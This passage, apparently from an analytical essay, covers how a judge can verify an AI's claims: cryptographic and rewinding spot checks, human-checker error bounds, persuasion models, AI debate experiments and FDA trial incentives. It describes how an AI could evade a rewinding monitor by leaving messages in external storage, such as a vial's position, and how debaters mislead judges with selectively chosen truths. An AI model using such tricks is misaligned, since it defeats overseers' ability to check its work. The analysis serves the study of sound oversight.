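The condition suits stored data better, because any table of results can be extended to a suitable polynomial. But the value of that polynomial at a random point generally depends on every entry in the table, so whoever answers the judge's query needs the whole table, and the judge has to trust them. For new experiments, therefore, robustness is the only one of the two conditions a judge could realistically expect to meet. It is most plausible when many measurements contribute to a total and the result isn't close.

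### Rewinding the AI

The spot checks that use the fewest resources rely on cryptography, which rests on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Guan and colleagues cite this result when they question whether oversight should depend on such assumptions.

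Their October 2026 protocol replaces the hash with the judge's control over the AI's memory. A judge who runs the AI on their own machine can save the AI's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another. The AI answers each question with no record of the others, so it can't adjust one answer to fit the rest.

The AI carries out the procedure and writes its record in an error-correcting code, so that any two different records differ in many places. The judge saves the AI's state and reads a few symbols of the record, restoring the AI to that state before each one. The judge uses these symbols to check whether the record leads to the claimed conclusion, then picks about 1.8/ε experiments at random, recovers the AI's stated results and runs those experiments itself. If the claim is false, there is at most a 1/12 chance that it passes with an invalid record, a 1/12 chance that the judge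 is misled about what the record contains, and a 1/6 chance that the spot checks don't catch it. These add up to the bound of 1/3.

The single-AI methods compare as follows, where *d* is the number of rounds of experiments that depend on earlier results:

| Method | Main requirement | Experiments the judge runs | What would let the AI cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks with a hash | Robust conclusion | On the order of 1/ε | Breaking the cryptography |
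| Spot checks without cryptography | Robust conclusion | On the order of *d*/ε, apart from logarithmic factors | Only luck, within the stated bound |
| Random field point | Low-degree oracle | 1 | Breaking the cryptography |
| Rewinding | Robust conclusion | On the order of 1/ε | Storage that the judge doesn't rewind |

Guan and colleagues emphasize the last entry in the table, that their guarantee fails if the AI can use external storage that the judge doesn't restore. A laboratory could easily provide such storage. An AI that controls a robot arm could leave a vial in a different rack, restart from the saved state and read its message from the vial's position. It would be safer to finish all the AI's experiments before the judge saves the AI's state, then cut the AI off from the laboratory.

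Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that uses only six pixels, like that of Irving and colleagues. The procedure ran it on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether they showed, for example, a 5. In tests on 50 images, the judge's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80 as the number of votes increased from 256 to about 67 million, because overturning a typical result would have required changing about 30% of the votes. With that margin, about 77 random checks reduce the chance of missing a lie to 1 in 2 trillion.

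At the largest size, the judge took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 16 milliseconds for running the whole procedure, while the AI took about 60 times as long as the procedure. These times come from looking up stored answers, so the judge would save much more time if each query were slow. The runs used honest provers, so they did not test the protection against lying, which only the proof supports. The researchers chose images whose 256-vote result was correct and had a margin of at least an eighth.

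Guan and colleagues admit that the judge didn't need the AI for this task. The judge could have sampled about as many votes itself and estimated the majority. With a margin of 31 percentage points, fewer than one in a million random samples of 77 votes would give the wrong majority. Guan and colleagues say the protocol is needed when a procedure processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later queries, and their test did neither.

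The protocol would be more useful for a drug screen in two rounds. Suppose an AI tests 10,000 compounds once, retests the 500 that look best and claims that at least 250 of those work, when only 50 do. The judge can't sample the second round alone, because it doesn't know which 500 compounds were retested. If it asked for a list, the AI could supply one that favors its claim. Under the protocol, the AI has to justify its selection using the first-round results. Each false reading changes the final count by at most one, so the AI must have falsified at least 200 of the 10,500 readings. The judge can find at least one false reading with 99% probability by running 240 random checks. These cost $48,000, while repeating every reading would cost $2.1 million.

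Many procedures that choose experiments one after another are less robust to errors. To find the dose of an inhibitor that slows urease to a tenth of its normal speed, a chemist might test the middle of a range, discard half and repeat. A wrong first reading puts every later test in the wrong half, so the judge has no robustness to rely on. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open which realistic oversight tasks would be robust enough.

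### When a person carries out the check

A person may also make mistakes when checking the AI's work. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September, allow for this with two bounds for each round. Let *p* be the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and let *h* be the lowest chance that they do carry it out correctly. A false claim fails if the person does the check properly and the check exposes the error, so it passes with probability at most:

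1 − *h*(1 − *p*)

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by this bound, so a stricter check raises it more. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 20, and rejects it after the first failed check or when the budget runs out. For a false claim, the average score never rises above 1, so the chance that the score reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, whatever the AI does. This holds even if the rounds are not independent. For a different limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, the person sets the target score to the reciprocal of that limit.

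The probability that the protocol accepts a true claim is at least the probability that every check goes well. To calculate the latter, multiply *h* by the chance that the AI gives an adequate answer in each round, then multiply the results across all rounds. This lower bound falls as rounds are added, so the need to accept true claims sets a maximum length for the review. The limit on false claims sets a minimum length, and in some cases no length satisfies both requirements.

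In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. In each round, the organiser checks one of 100 requirements at random and judges it correctly 90% of the time. The schedule must pass 332 checks to keep the chance of accepting it below 5% even if only one requirement fails. A schedule without conflicts is then guaranteed only a 0.9³³² chance of being accepted, which is practically zero. To guarantee 90%, the organiser could make only about one mistake in 2,800 checks, assuming that the AI always answers adequately. Random draws are also wasteful with a list this short, because going through it twice takes 200 checks and misses a single conflict at most 1% of the time.

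For the twelve urease claims, the same calculation requires 39 passed checks if the technician runs each check properly 90% of the time. A true claim is then guaranteed only a 1.6% chance of passing them all. If the technician runs each check properly 99.9% of the time, 35 passed checks are enough, and a true claim has at least a 96% chance of passing them all.

Splitting the work into smaller checks can still help. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two matrices. Redoing the whole multiplication exposes any error if the person does it correctly, but in their example this happens only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass 6.2% of the time. The alternative is five small randomized checks, which are easier to carry out. Each misses a wrong product up to half the time, but together they accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct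 one at least 91% of the time. The researchers assumed these reliabilities rather than measuring them. If they halve the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it also meets their targets for rejecting wrong products and accepting correct ones.

Nobody has yet measured *h* for people doing such reviews. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but the questioner followed no prescribed checks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted unchanged 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25% of its right ones. On the easier GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 15% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. A long conversation with an AI is therefore weak evidence for its claim unless some of the questions have a known chance of exposing an error.

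Human mistakes would also affect the two-round drug screen. If the judge's technician runs each of the 240 checks correctly 99% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed to pass them all only 9% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the judge can repeat each failed check twice and reject the claim only if at least one repeat also disagrees with the record. This takes about five extra assays on average and lets a true claim pass 95% of the time.

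Mistakes in the AI's record are harder to deal with. If 1% of its honest readings are wrong, the record contains about 105 false entries, and repeating the check only confirms that they are false. The judge has to distinguish a record with 1% honest errors from one with at least 1.9% false entries. Even if every check is accurate, the judge needs almost 2,000 of them to keep the chance of a wrong verdict at 5% in each direction.

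## One check against a speaker who chooses what can be tested

In the drug screen, the judge could rerun any reading in the AI's record, and the readings to rerun were drawn at random. The party making a claim often has more control over what gets tested. A debater can offer its best result for testing and say little about the others, or it can hold the only sample. Economists have studied a small version of this problem, in which a speaker knows two facts and a listener can check only one of them.

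### Two references and one phone call

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) describe a worker who has held two similar jobs. An employer wants to hire the worker if their average performance in those jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one of the previous employers. The worker knows how both jobs went, wants the new job regardless, and can claim anything.

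Suppose each worker's two old jobs have scores between 0 and 1, all pairs of scores are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire workers whose scores add up to at least 1. Half of all workers meet this standard. If she ignores what the worker says and always asks about the earlier job, she does best by hiring workers who scored at least 0.5 in that job, and she is wrong about a quarter of all workers.

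She does better if the worker chooses. The worker names one of the jobs, she phones to check the score, and she hires if it is at least some threshold *t*. Picture every pair of scores as a point in a square, and take thresholds of one half or more. She wrongly hires workers who have one score of at least *t* but a sum below 1. These workers fill two triangles with a combined area of (1 − *t*)². She wrongly rejects workers whose scores are both below *t* but add up to at least 1, and they fill a triangle of area (2*t* − 1)²/2. Her total error is:

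(1 − *t*)² + (2*t* − 1)²/2

The slope of this expression is 6*t* − 4, so the error is lowest at *t* = 2/3, where it is 1/9 + 1/18, or 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein give the same threshold and error, and prove that no other rule does better.

The threshold is above one half because the worker will name the better job. If the employer had picked a job at random and heard a score of 0.6, the other score would be at least 0.4, which is high enough, 60% of the time. When the worker picks the job, the employer knows that the other score is at most 0.6, so the chance that it reaches 0.4 is only one in three. If she hears 2/3, the chance that the other score is high enough is exactly one half, so she has no reason to break her own rule after the phone call.

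Random checking doesn't help here. Suppose the worker states both scores, and the employer phones about one randomly chosen job and hires the worker if the score stated for that job is true. An undeserving worker can tell the truth about one job, claim a perfect score in the other and get hired half the time. Since half the workers are undeserving, the employer is again wrong about a quarter of all workers.

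The proof that 1/6 is the minimum uses groups of three workers. Dana scored 0.6 in both jobs and deserves to be hired. Eli scored 0.6 in the earlier job and 0.2 in the later one, Fay scored the reverse, and neither deserves to be hired. Eli and Fay can both say whatever Dana says. The employer makes a mistake if she responds by rejecting Dana. If she phones about the earlier job and hires when she hears 0.6, Eli can be hired by saying what Dana says, and if she phones about the later job, Fay can. So the employer's chances of error on the three workers add up to at least 1, even if she chooses at random. Glazer and Rubinstein divide part of the square into non-overlapping groups like this one, and the errors on these groups alone add up to at least 1/6.

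The trio also limits what one check can guarantee for each worker. If deserving workers get the job with probability at least *c* and undeserving ones with probability at most *s*, the three chances of error are at most 1 − *c*, *s* and *s*. They must add up to at least 1, so *s* is at least half of *c*. Random checking reaches this limit, with *c* at 1 and *s* at 1/2. The threshold rule has a lower average error but offers no such guarantee, since a worker with scores of 0.7 and 0 always gets the job. One hired worker in five is undeserving under the threshold rule, compared with one in three under random checking. These figures hold only if the scores are spread evenly.

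For other questions, random checking is the best rule. In another example adapted from Glazer and Rubinstein, a urease blocker is worth buying if it works in at least two of three soils (clay, sand and loam). Each of the eight combinations of results is equally likely, and the judge can test only one soil. The defender names two soils, and the judge tests one of them at random. The judge can go wrong only if the compound works in exactly one soil, as it does in three of the eight combinations, and in those cases the judge is wrong half the time. The average error is therefore 3/16, or about 19%, compared with 25% for the best rule without randomness.

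With two facts and one check, the judge can always keep its average error to a third or less. If fewer than a third of claims are true, it can reject them all. Otherwise, it can check one fact at random.

### When one random check reveals everything

The employer can only hire or reject, but Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, let the speaker's reward vary by degrees and show that a single check can then be enough to learn everything. In the opening example, a firm wants to know how good a job candidate is at maths and coding, but can test only one of these skills. The candidate knows both scores and wants the firm to believe their sum is as high as possible, perhaps because his salary depends on it.

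The firm asks him for both scores. If he reports *x* for maths and *y* for coding, he takes the maths test with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*) and the coding test otherwise. If the result contradicts his report, the firm treats him as having no skill in either.

Suppose he scores 0.8 in maths and 0.2 in coding. If he tells the truth, the firm credits him with a total of 1.0 whichever test he takes. If he claims 0.8 in both, the firm credits him with 1.6 when it tests maths and nothing when it tests coding. Each test happens half the time, so he averages 0.8. A bigger lie about coding would raise his total when the firm tests maths, but it would also make the coding test more likely, and his average would still be 0.8.

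Whether one check is enough depends on how the speaker's reward combines the two facts. Carroll and Egorov prove that, with two skills, one check can reveal both exactly when the reward for having both is never more than the reward for maths alone plus the reward for coding alone. If the salary depends on the better skill, the firm tests whichever skill the candidate reports as higher. If it depends on the worse skill, no rule for choosing the test works. A candidate with 1 in maths and 0 in coding then earns nothing by telling the truth, so he would claim 1 in both unless the firm were certain to test coding. A candidate with the opposite scores would do the same unless the firm were certain to test maths, and the firm can't give both tests.

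For larger numbers of skills, they show that full learning is possible when the reward is submodular, meaning that each skill adds less to the reward the more the candidate has of the others. It is impossible when the reward is strictly supermodular, meaning that each skill adds more. A bonus that grows with the square of the total is strictly supermodular. In a version of the firm's rule where the candidate reports only the odds and the firm works out the untested score from the tested one, he could lie by asking for even odds. The firm would then believe his total was 1.6 half the time and 0.4 otherwise. These average 1.0, so lying gains him nothing if he is paid for the total, but if he is paid for its square, he averages 1.36 instead of 1.

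The hiring decision in Glazer and Rubinstein's example fails the condition too. Dana gets the job with scores of 0.6 and 0.6, but no one gets it with a 0.6 and a 0. The twelve urease claims are an extreme case. By the reasoning in Carroll and Egorov's proof, the judge must test each claim with a probability at least equal to the share of the reward that the speaker would lose if that claim were false. If acceptance requires all twelve claims, the speaker would lose the whole reward for any false one, so the judge has to test all twelve. If the speaker instead earns a twelfth of the reward for each claim that the judge believes, testing one claim at random is enough. A speaker with eleven true claims earns 11/12 of the reward by admitting that the other is false. If it claims all twelve, it earns the full reward 11 times out of 12, which is no better on average, and a small penalty for a proven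 lie would make lying worse than admitting the false claim.

Carroll and Egorov assume that the listener can't change the speaker's reward, but developers who train a debater can. They could reward it for each claim the judge believes, learn which claims are true, and then decide whether to accept the conclusion. This would separate the debater's reward from the decision, at least in training. It would not help if the debater had some other incentive to get the conclusion accepted, because its effective payoff would again be all or nothing.

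The method also requires a speaker who knows all the answers and a test that doesn't err. An assay that misreads one time in ten would make an honest speaker look like a liar just as often. Carroll and Egorov note that rules based on exact reports fail when tests are noisy. In an earlier version of the paper, they gave an example in which the firm could still learn nearly everything from reported odds if the noise was small.

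### Choosing which pixels the judge sees

A debater who cannot lie can still mislead a judge by choosing which true facts to reveal. Irving and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a handwritten-digit game in which every revealed pixel was real. They had trained the judge only on sets of four or six inked pixels picked at random. Each debater named a digit, and the judge ruled for the one it rated more likely.

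The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, so they played almost as well as possible against it. For each image, the honest side had to beat all nine possible lies. In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar commits to a digit | Honest side wins, liar doesn't commit |
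|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

With four pixels, debate improves the judge's accuracy over random evidence by 37 percentage points if the liar has to commit to an answer beforehand, and by about 12 if not. This is a reason for a judge who pays for experiments to make both sides state their predictions before the test.

The judge in this game made the same mistake as an employer who hires at 0.5. It was trained on random pixels, so it treated the revealed pixels as a random sample even though two opposing debaters had chosen them. A judge trained on the debates might have done better. Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent and how much from having an expert choose the evidence.

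Later image debates gave the judge words instead of pixels. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had pairs of vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, argue over questions about images. The judge was a language model that could not see the image and received only the debaters' descriptions and arguments. The debaters could have made up any of the evidence it received.

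The debaters argued only when they disagreed, and each defended the answer it had given. On these questions, the weakest debater had been right 30.7% of the time on its own, and the judge was right 59.3% of the time after debates involving that model. For the strongest debater, the figures were 55.0% and 60.5%. In consultancy, where the strongest model argued alone and the judge questioned it, the judge was right 59.9% of the time, so adding an opponent raised the judge's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

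These results provide little evidence about a speaker who tries to deceive. Nobody trained the debaters to win, and no debater had to defend an answer it hadn't given. The judge was a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, while the debaters had about 7 billion each, so the judge may have found some of the errors through its own reasoning.

Debates about written stories are closer to the pixel game, because the judge can see real pieces of the text. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge could see a short story only through quotes. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but not when a lone consultant was trained to be more persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared several kinds of task and found that debate beat consultancy on all of them when the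 consultant was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer to defend. Debate also beat a judge working alone on questions about a text the judge had not seen, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Part of the advantage on unseen texts probably comes simply from letting the judge read some of the relevant passages.

### Debates made only of true facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turned the pixel game into a mathematical model called feature debate. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to a question is a quantity that depends on them. Both debaters know the whole world. Each proposes an answer, then they take turns revealing *N* features each. The judge updates its beliefs correctly, except that it doesn't account for the debaters choosing the evidence. Each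 debater's reward depends on how close its answer is to the judge's final belief, compared with the opponent's answer.

The judge can verify one feature per debate. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their model because this one check is enough to deter lying, as one pixel was in the cat-and-dog game. The remaining danger is that a debater misleads the judge by choosing which true features to reveal.

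If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate always reaches the true answer, because the honest side can reveal all of them by itself. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible in the worst case and one half on average. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which debates fail when they are too short.

One sort of claim, like the urease claim, requires many facts to be true at once. Suppose the judge initially gives each of the twelve supporting claims an even chance of being true, and each debater may reveal six facts. The honest debater reveals that six of the claims are true. The liar, who wants the judge to reject the compound, reveals six facts about something else. The judge then gives the remaining six claims a 1 in 64 chance of all being true and sides with the liar.

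Questions about whether a total is odd or even cause a different problem. If every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the judge's belief stays at one half until it has seen the last relevant feature, and a debater can avoid revealing that feature. If 1s are rare, the judge is nearly always confident that no more remain. Each new 1 flips its verdict, so it ends up agreeing with whoever revealed the last 1.

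A liar can also waste the honest side's turns. For example, Bob might reveal that someone moved the plate reader halfway through the urease assay. The judge becomes suspicious, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal that the control wells gave the same readings before and after the move. If each such doubt takes several facts to answer, she runs out of turns before she can present her main evidence.

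Debates work better when each fact is independent evidence for or against a claim. The judge can then multiply the odds, and each side's best strategy is to reveal its strongest evidence first. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that the compound works. The defender has five results that are each three times as likely if it works, and the opponent has one result that is nine times as likely if it doesn't. All six results together favour the compound by 27 to 1. If each side may reveal only one result, the odds are 3 to 1 against the compound. If each may reveal up to two, the odds are even. They rise to 3 to 1 in favour with a limit of three, and to 27 to 1 with a limit of five. A short debate therefore favours a side with a few strong results over a side with many weak ones. Debaters are rewarded for matching the judge's final belief, so in the shortest debate both would start by saying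 that the compound has a 25% chance of working.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest a warning sign a judge can check without knowing the truth. If swapping the order of the debaters changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. The digit game fits this pattern. With four pixels and a liar who didn't have to commit, the honest side won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. When the liar had to commit, the gap shrank to about three points and the honest side won far more often.

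Debate fails on the twelve claims because debaters in the model can only reveal single facts and can't make general statements. If Alice could state that all twelve claims were true, one test would be enough, as in the one-query protocol. Kovařík and Carey expect such commitments to be critical to whether debate works. But a commitment is useful only if the dispute can end in a claim the judge can test.

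### What no experiment can separate

Kovařík and Carey define an experiment as a way for the judge to learn that the actual world belongs to some set of worlds. For instance, an assay that shows urease slowing down rules out the worlds where it doesn't slow down, but can't distinguish between the worlds that remain. This definition implies a limit on what a judge can certify.

Suppose Alice claims that farmers can use the compound for ten years without harming their soil bacteria, and the judge has to decide this year. She is right in the harmless world, but in the harmful world the bacteria begin to die in the eighth year, and the two worlds look the same until then. The claim about the eighth year is untestable because no experiment the judge can afford this year would give different results in the two worlds.

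1. In the harmless world, Alice honestly says that the soil will be fine. Bob wants to win, so he says what he would say if he knew that the bacteria would die.
2. In the harmful world, Bob makes the same statements honestly. Alice says what she would have said in the harmless world.
3. The judge hears the same debate in both worlds, orders the same experiments and gets the same results. If the experiments are noisy, each possible result has the same probability in both worlds. The judge therefore accepts the claim with the same probability in both.
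4. Completeness requires this probability to be at least *c*, because the claim is true in the harmless world and Alice defends it honestly. Soundness requires it to be at most *s*, because the claim is false in the harmful world and Bob opposes it honestly.

So *c* can't be greater than *s*, but a useful judge needs *c* above one half and *s* below it. The same argument applies whenever changing only untestable leaf claims would reverse the conclusion. The argument doesn't depend on the number of experiments, so a larger budget helps only if it makes one of those claims testable. More rounds and cross-examination don't help as long as each debater can work out how an honest debater would answer in the other world.

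Carroll and Egorov's inequality supports the same conclusion. A firm with no coding test has zero probability of testing coding, so it can learn everything only if coding skill adds nothing to the candidate's reward. The judge in Adhikari and Lapata's debates was even more limited, since it couldn't test any claim about the image. Its accuracy depended on debaters who weren't trying to fool it.

By contrast, a claim that is merely hard to test can be checked with a finite number of samples, though they may be expensive. Suppose some early change in the soil shows up in 52% of samples in the harmful world and 50% in the harmless one. One sample can then make the judge's probability of accepting differ by at most two percentage points between the two worlds, so *m* samples can separate *c* from *s* by at most 0.02*m*. By this bound, the judge needs at least 40 samples to reach a *c* of 0.9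 and an *s* of 0.1, and a judge who simply counts positive samples would need about 4,100. The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved for trees of claims also stays finite, because it assumes that the judge can test every leaf.

The judge may still have useful background knowledge. If 95% of similar compounds have turned out harmless, a judge who accepts every new one as harmless will be wrong 5% of the time on average. But this figure comes from past compounds, not the debate, and it becomes unreliable if the defender chooses which compounds to put forward.

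### Ruling against a case that rests on an untestable claim

One remedy is for the judge to accept a conclusion only if it follows from the claims that pass their tests alone. An untestable lie then can't lead the judge to accept a false conclusion, but the judge also rejects true conclusions it can't confirm.

The hiring example shows how much this can cost. Suppose the worker's later employer has gone out of business, so only the earlier score is testable. Under the strict rule, the employer may hire only if the missing score couldn't matter, which requires a perfect score in the earlier job. She therefore hires practically nobody. The table gives each rule's mistakes as a share of all workers:

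| What the employer can check, and her rule | Undeserving workers hired | Deserving workers rejected | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either job; the worker picks one, and she hires at 2/3 or more | 11.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Either job; she picks one at random and hires if the worker's report is true | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Earlier job only; she hires at 1/2 or more | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Earlier job only; she hires only if the missing score can't matter | 0% | 50% | 50% |

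The strict rule has the highest total error, but it never leads her to hire an undeserving worker. It makes sense if a bad hire would be far worse than missing a good one. For the soil claim, it means rejecting the compound whether or not it is harmful.

It also matters why a fact is untestable. If the later employer closed by chance, she learns nothing from the missing score, and her best rule is wrong 25% of the time. If the worker chose which of the two references to keep, she knows the remaining one is the better one, so she can use the threshold of 2/3 and reduce her error to 16.7%. If she wrongly assumed that chance had removed the other reference, she would hire at 1/2 and be wrong about a quarter of all workers, all of them undeserving people she had hired. So a speaker's control over the evidence does less damage when the judge knows about it and allows for it.

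Ruling against untestable cases may also push debaters towards arguments the judge can test. Suppose Alice defends the urease claim with a published study that leaves out the protocol, so the judge has no good way to repeat it. She could support the same conclusion with a new assay of the compound itself, and the threat of losing gives her a reason to do so. The rule then rejects a true claim only if no testable argument for it exists or Alice can't find one.

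But an opponent can exploit the rule. If Bob has access to the only sample, he can use it up and then object that nobody can test Alice's claim. He can also keep asking about smaller details until he reaches one that left no trace, such as whether the technician was paying attention. The judge could require Bob to describe two worlds in which every affordable experiment would give the same results but the conclusion would differ. Alice could answer by naming an affordable experiment that would tell them apart. The judge would also need to keep the sample away from both debaters.

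Irving and colleagues propose a milder approach for questions that are too hard to settle, in which the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the soil debate, Bob could say that nobody can know this year what will happen in the eighth year, and he would win unless Alice could name a test. If he won, the judge would record the question as undecided and would not treat Alice's claim as false. Kovařík and Carey similarly suggest that a judge might be allowed to ignore uninformative debates.

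Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance always wins. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but they might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't win by pointing that out. After a verdict of "undecided", farmers also still have to choose whether to use the compound this spring. If they treat the verdict as a no, they will go without a harmless compound until someone finishes a trial lasting at least eight years.

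## Drug approval: noisy trials chosen by a party that gains

Drug regulators treat an undecided claim as a no. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds substantial evidence that it works, and the company has to supply that evidence. The FDA is therefore a judge that relies on expensive, noisy experiments run by a party that profits from approval. Economists and statisticians have worked out when such a judge can expect companies not to seek approval for useless drugs.

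### Who chooses and who pays

The company picks the drug, the disease and the dose, then designs the trials and pays for them. Writing from inside the FDA, Prasad and Makary (2026) put the cost of a pivotal trial (a trial meant to support approval) at $30 million to $150 million in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*.

Companies have to settle much of the analysis before they see any results. In its draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), released for comment in June, the FDA asks companies to discuss their approach by the end of phase 2, the mid-sized trials that come before the large ones. Each company should specify its main analysis in advance, in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and say how it will handle multiple doses or outcomes. A useless drug passes the usual test by luck 2.5% of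 the time.

The FDA then examines any trial data it considers relevant, and a sound trial that found no effect can cast doubt on one that succeeded. So the company has less freedom to choose its evidence than the worker who could name the better of two references.

The FDA traditionally relied on two successful trials. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one was already the most common number of studies behind a new drug's approval from 2017.

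### When a false claim is worth a trial

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, treats drug approval as a game between a regulator and a company. The regulator announces a test. The company, which knows how good its drug is, then decides whether to run a trial. The trial costs *C* whether or not it succeeds, and approval is worth *R* to the company. If the drug passes with probability *p*, the company's expected profit is *pR* − *C*.

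For a useless drug, *p* is the test's false-positive rate, which is the judge's *s*. If *sR* is greater than *C*, a company can expect to make money from a drug it knows is useless. A company that cares only about expected profit therefore stays out only if:

*sR* ≤ *C*

When the two sides are equal, the company expects to break even and has no reason to enter.

Suppose approval is worth 100 to a company, a trial costs 4 and the false-positive rate is 5%. A company with a useless drug can then expect to make 5 from a trial that costs 4, so running one is profitable on average. A thousand such companies would spend 4,000 on trials and win about 50 approvals, worth 5,000 in total. The regulator could remove this expected profit by lowering the false-positive rate to 4% or by requiring a trial that costs at least 5. A company whose drug passes 80% of the time expects a profit of 76, so it would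 still have a strong reason to run a trial after either change.

In this model, the judge's choice of test also affects how many false claims it hears. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a $10 million trial that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million, so it does. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% turns the company's expected gain back into a loss of $5 million.

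Tetenov concludes that a test's significance level should be *C*/*R* instead of a conventional figure like 5%. If companies ran trials regardless of the rules, a regulator who wanted to rule out any expected harm would have to reject every drug. Deterring companies from testing bad drugs gives the same protection and still allows good drugs to be approved.

This policy suits a regulator who expects many bad proposals. In an earlier version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), Tetenov argues that the supply of bad ideas may be almost unlimited, since anyone could come up with thousands of worthless school reforms. Regulators can't easily check this, because they never see the proposals their rules deter. A more optimistic regulator would choose a looser test, accepting some slightly harmful proposals to approve more good ones.

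### What approval has to be worth

Tetenov (2017) applies the formula to drugs in the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*. Phase III trials, the large final ones, cost $119.2 million on average. Tetenov estimated the average profit from approval at $802 million, using research spending per approved drug as a stand-in. Dividing the cost by the profit gives a test level of 14.9%, so the usual 5% would be a strong deterrent for an average drug. Drugs in the top tenth have about 5.5 times the average sales, which lowers their level to 2.7%.

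Bates and colleagues looked at cheaper trials and more profitable drugs. They assumed a total trial cost of $50 million, well below some estimates, because a company that was bluffing would choose cheap, small trials. They then calculated what a company could expect to earn from a placebo under three simplified versions of FDA practice:

| Rule for approval | Chance a placebo passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
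|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, either significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than normal practice, but Bates and colleagues point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved after two trials, one with a significant result and one without. Their figures leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers who refuse to pay for a doubtful drug. They also assume that the company knows its drug is useless, though companies seldom know this.

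Moving from two trials to one greatly weakens the deterrent if the false-positive rate per trial stays at 2.5%. If a trial costs $30 million, testing a useless drug becomes profitable on average once approval is worth more than $1.2 billion. If the company also had to run a second trial after passing the first, approval would have to be worth more than about $49 billion. In response to concerns about weaker standards, Prasad and Makary argue that modern biology provides other evidence that a drug works. The FDA also warns in its draft that a 2.5% level may be too loose for a single trial when there was little prior reason to expect success. The condition still applies, but *s* now depends on how often a useless drug comes with convincing supporting evidence, which is much harder to calculate.

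Prasad had previously warned about this kind of gamble in a thought experiment about cancer drugs. Prasad and colleagues calculated that 20 trials of inert compounds would cost $440 million and produce one success by chance, while a typical new cancer drug had brought in $1.67 billion in revenue in about four years. The Cancer Letter published three anonymous reviews of the argument in *Reviews of Prasad's "thought experiment"*. One reviewer raised the cost per trial from $22 million to $39 million by including earlier phases, and halved the false-positive rate because half of the false positives at the 5% level favour the control group. The reviewer also replaced revenue with an estimated profit of $500 million.

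Prasad and co-author Christopher McCabe answered that they had chosen the 5% rate deliberately, that companies often retest drugs whose early costs they have already paid, and that sales continue for many years. The gamble is profitable in the original version, where *sR* is $83.5 million and the cost is $22 million, but not in the reviewer's version, where *sR* is $12.5 million and the cost is $39 million.

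The regulator might not have to estimate *R*. Bates and colleagues propose letting each company choose its own test and a cap on its profits, as long as a useless drug would earn no more on average than the trial costs. A company that expects to earn at most 100 from a trial costing 4 would then choose a test that a useless drug passes 4% of the time, because that test offers the best chance of the full reward. However, the FDA doesn't cap profits.

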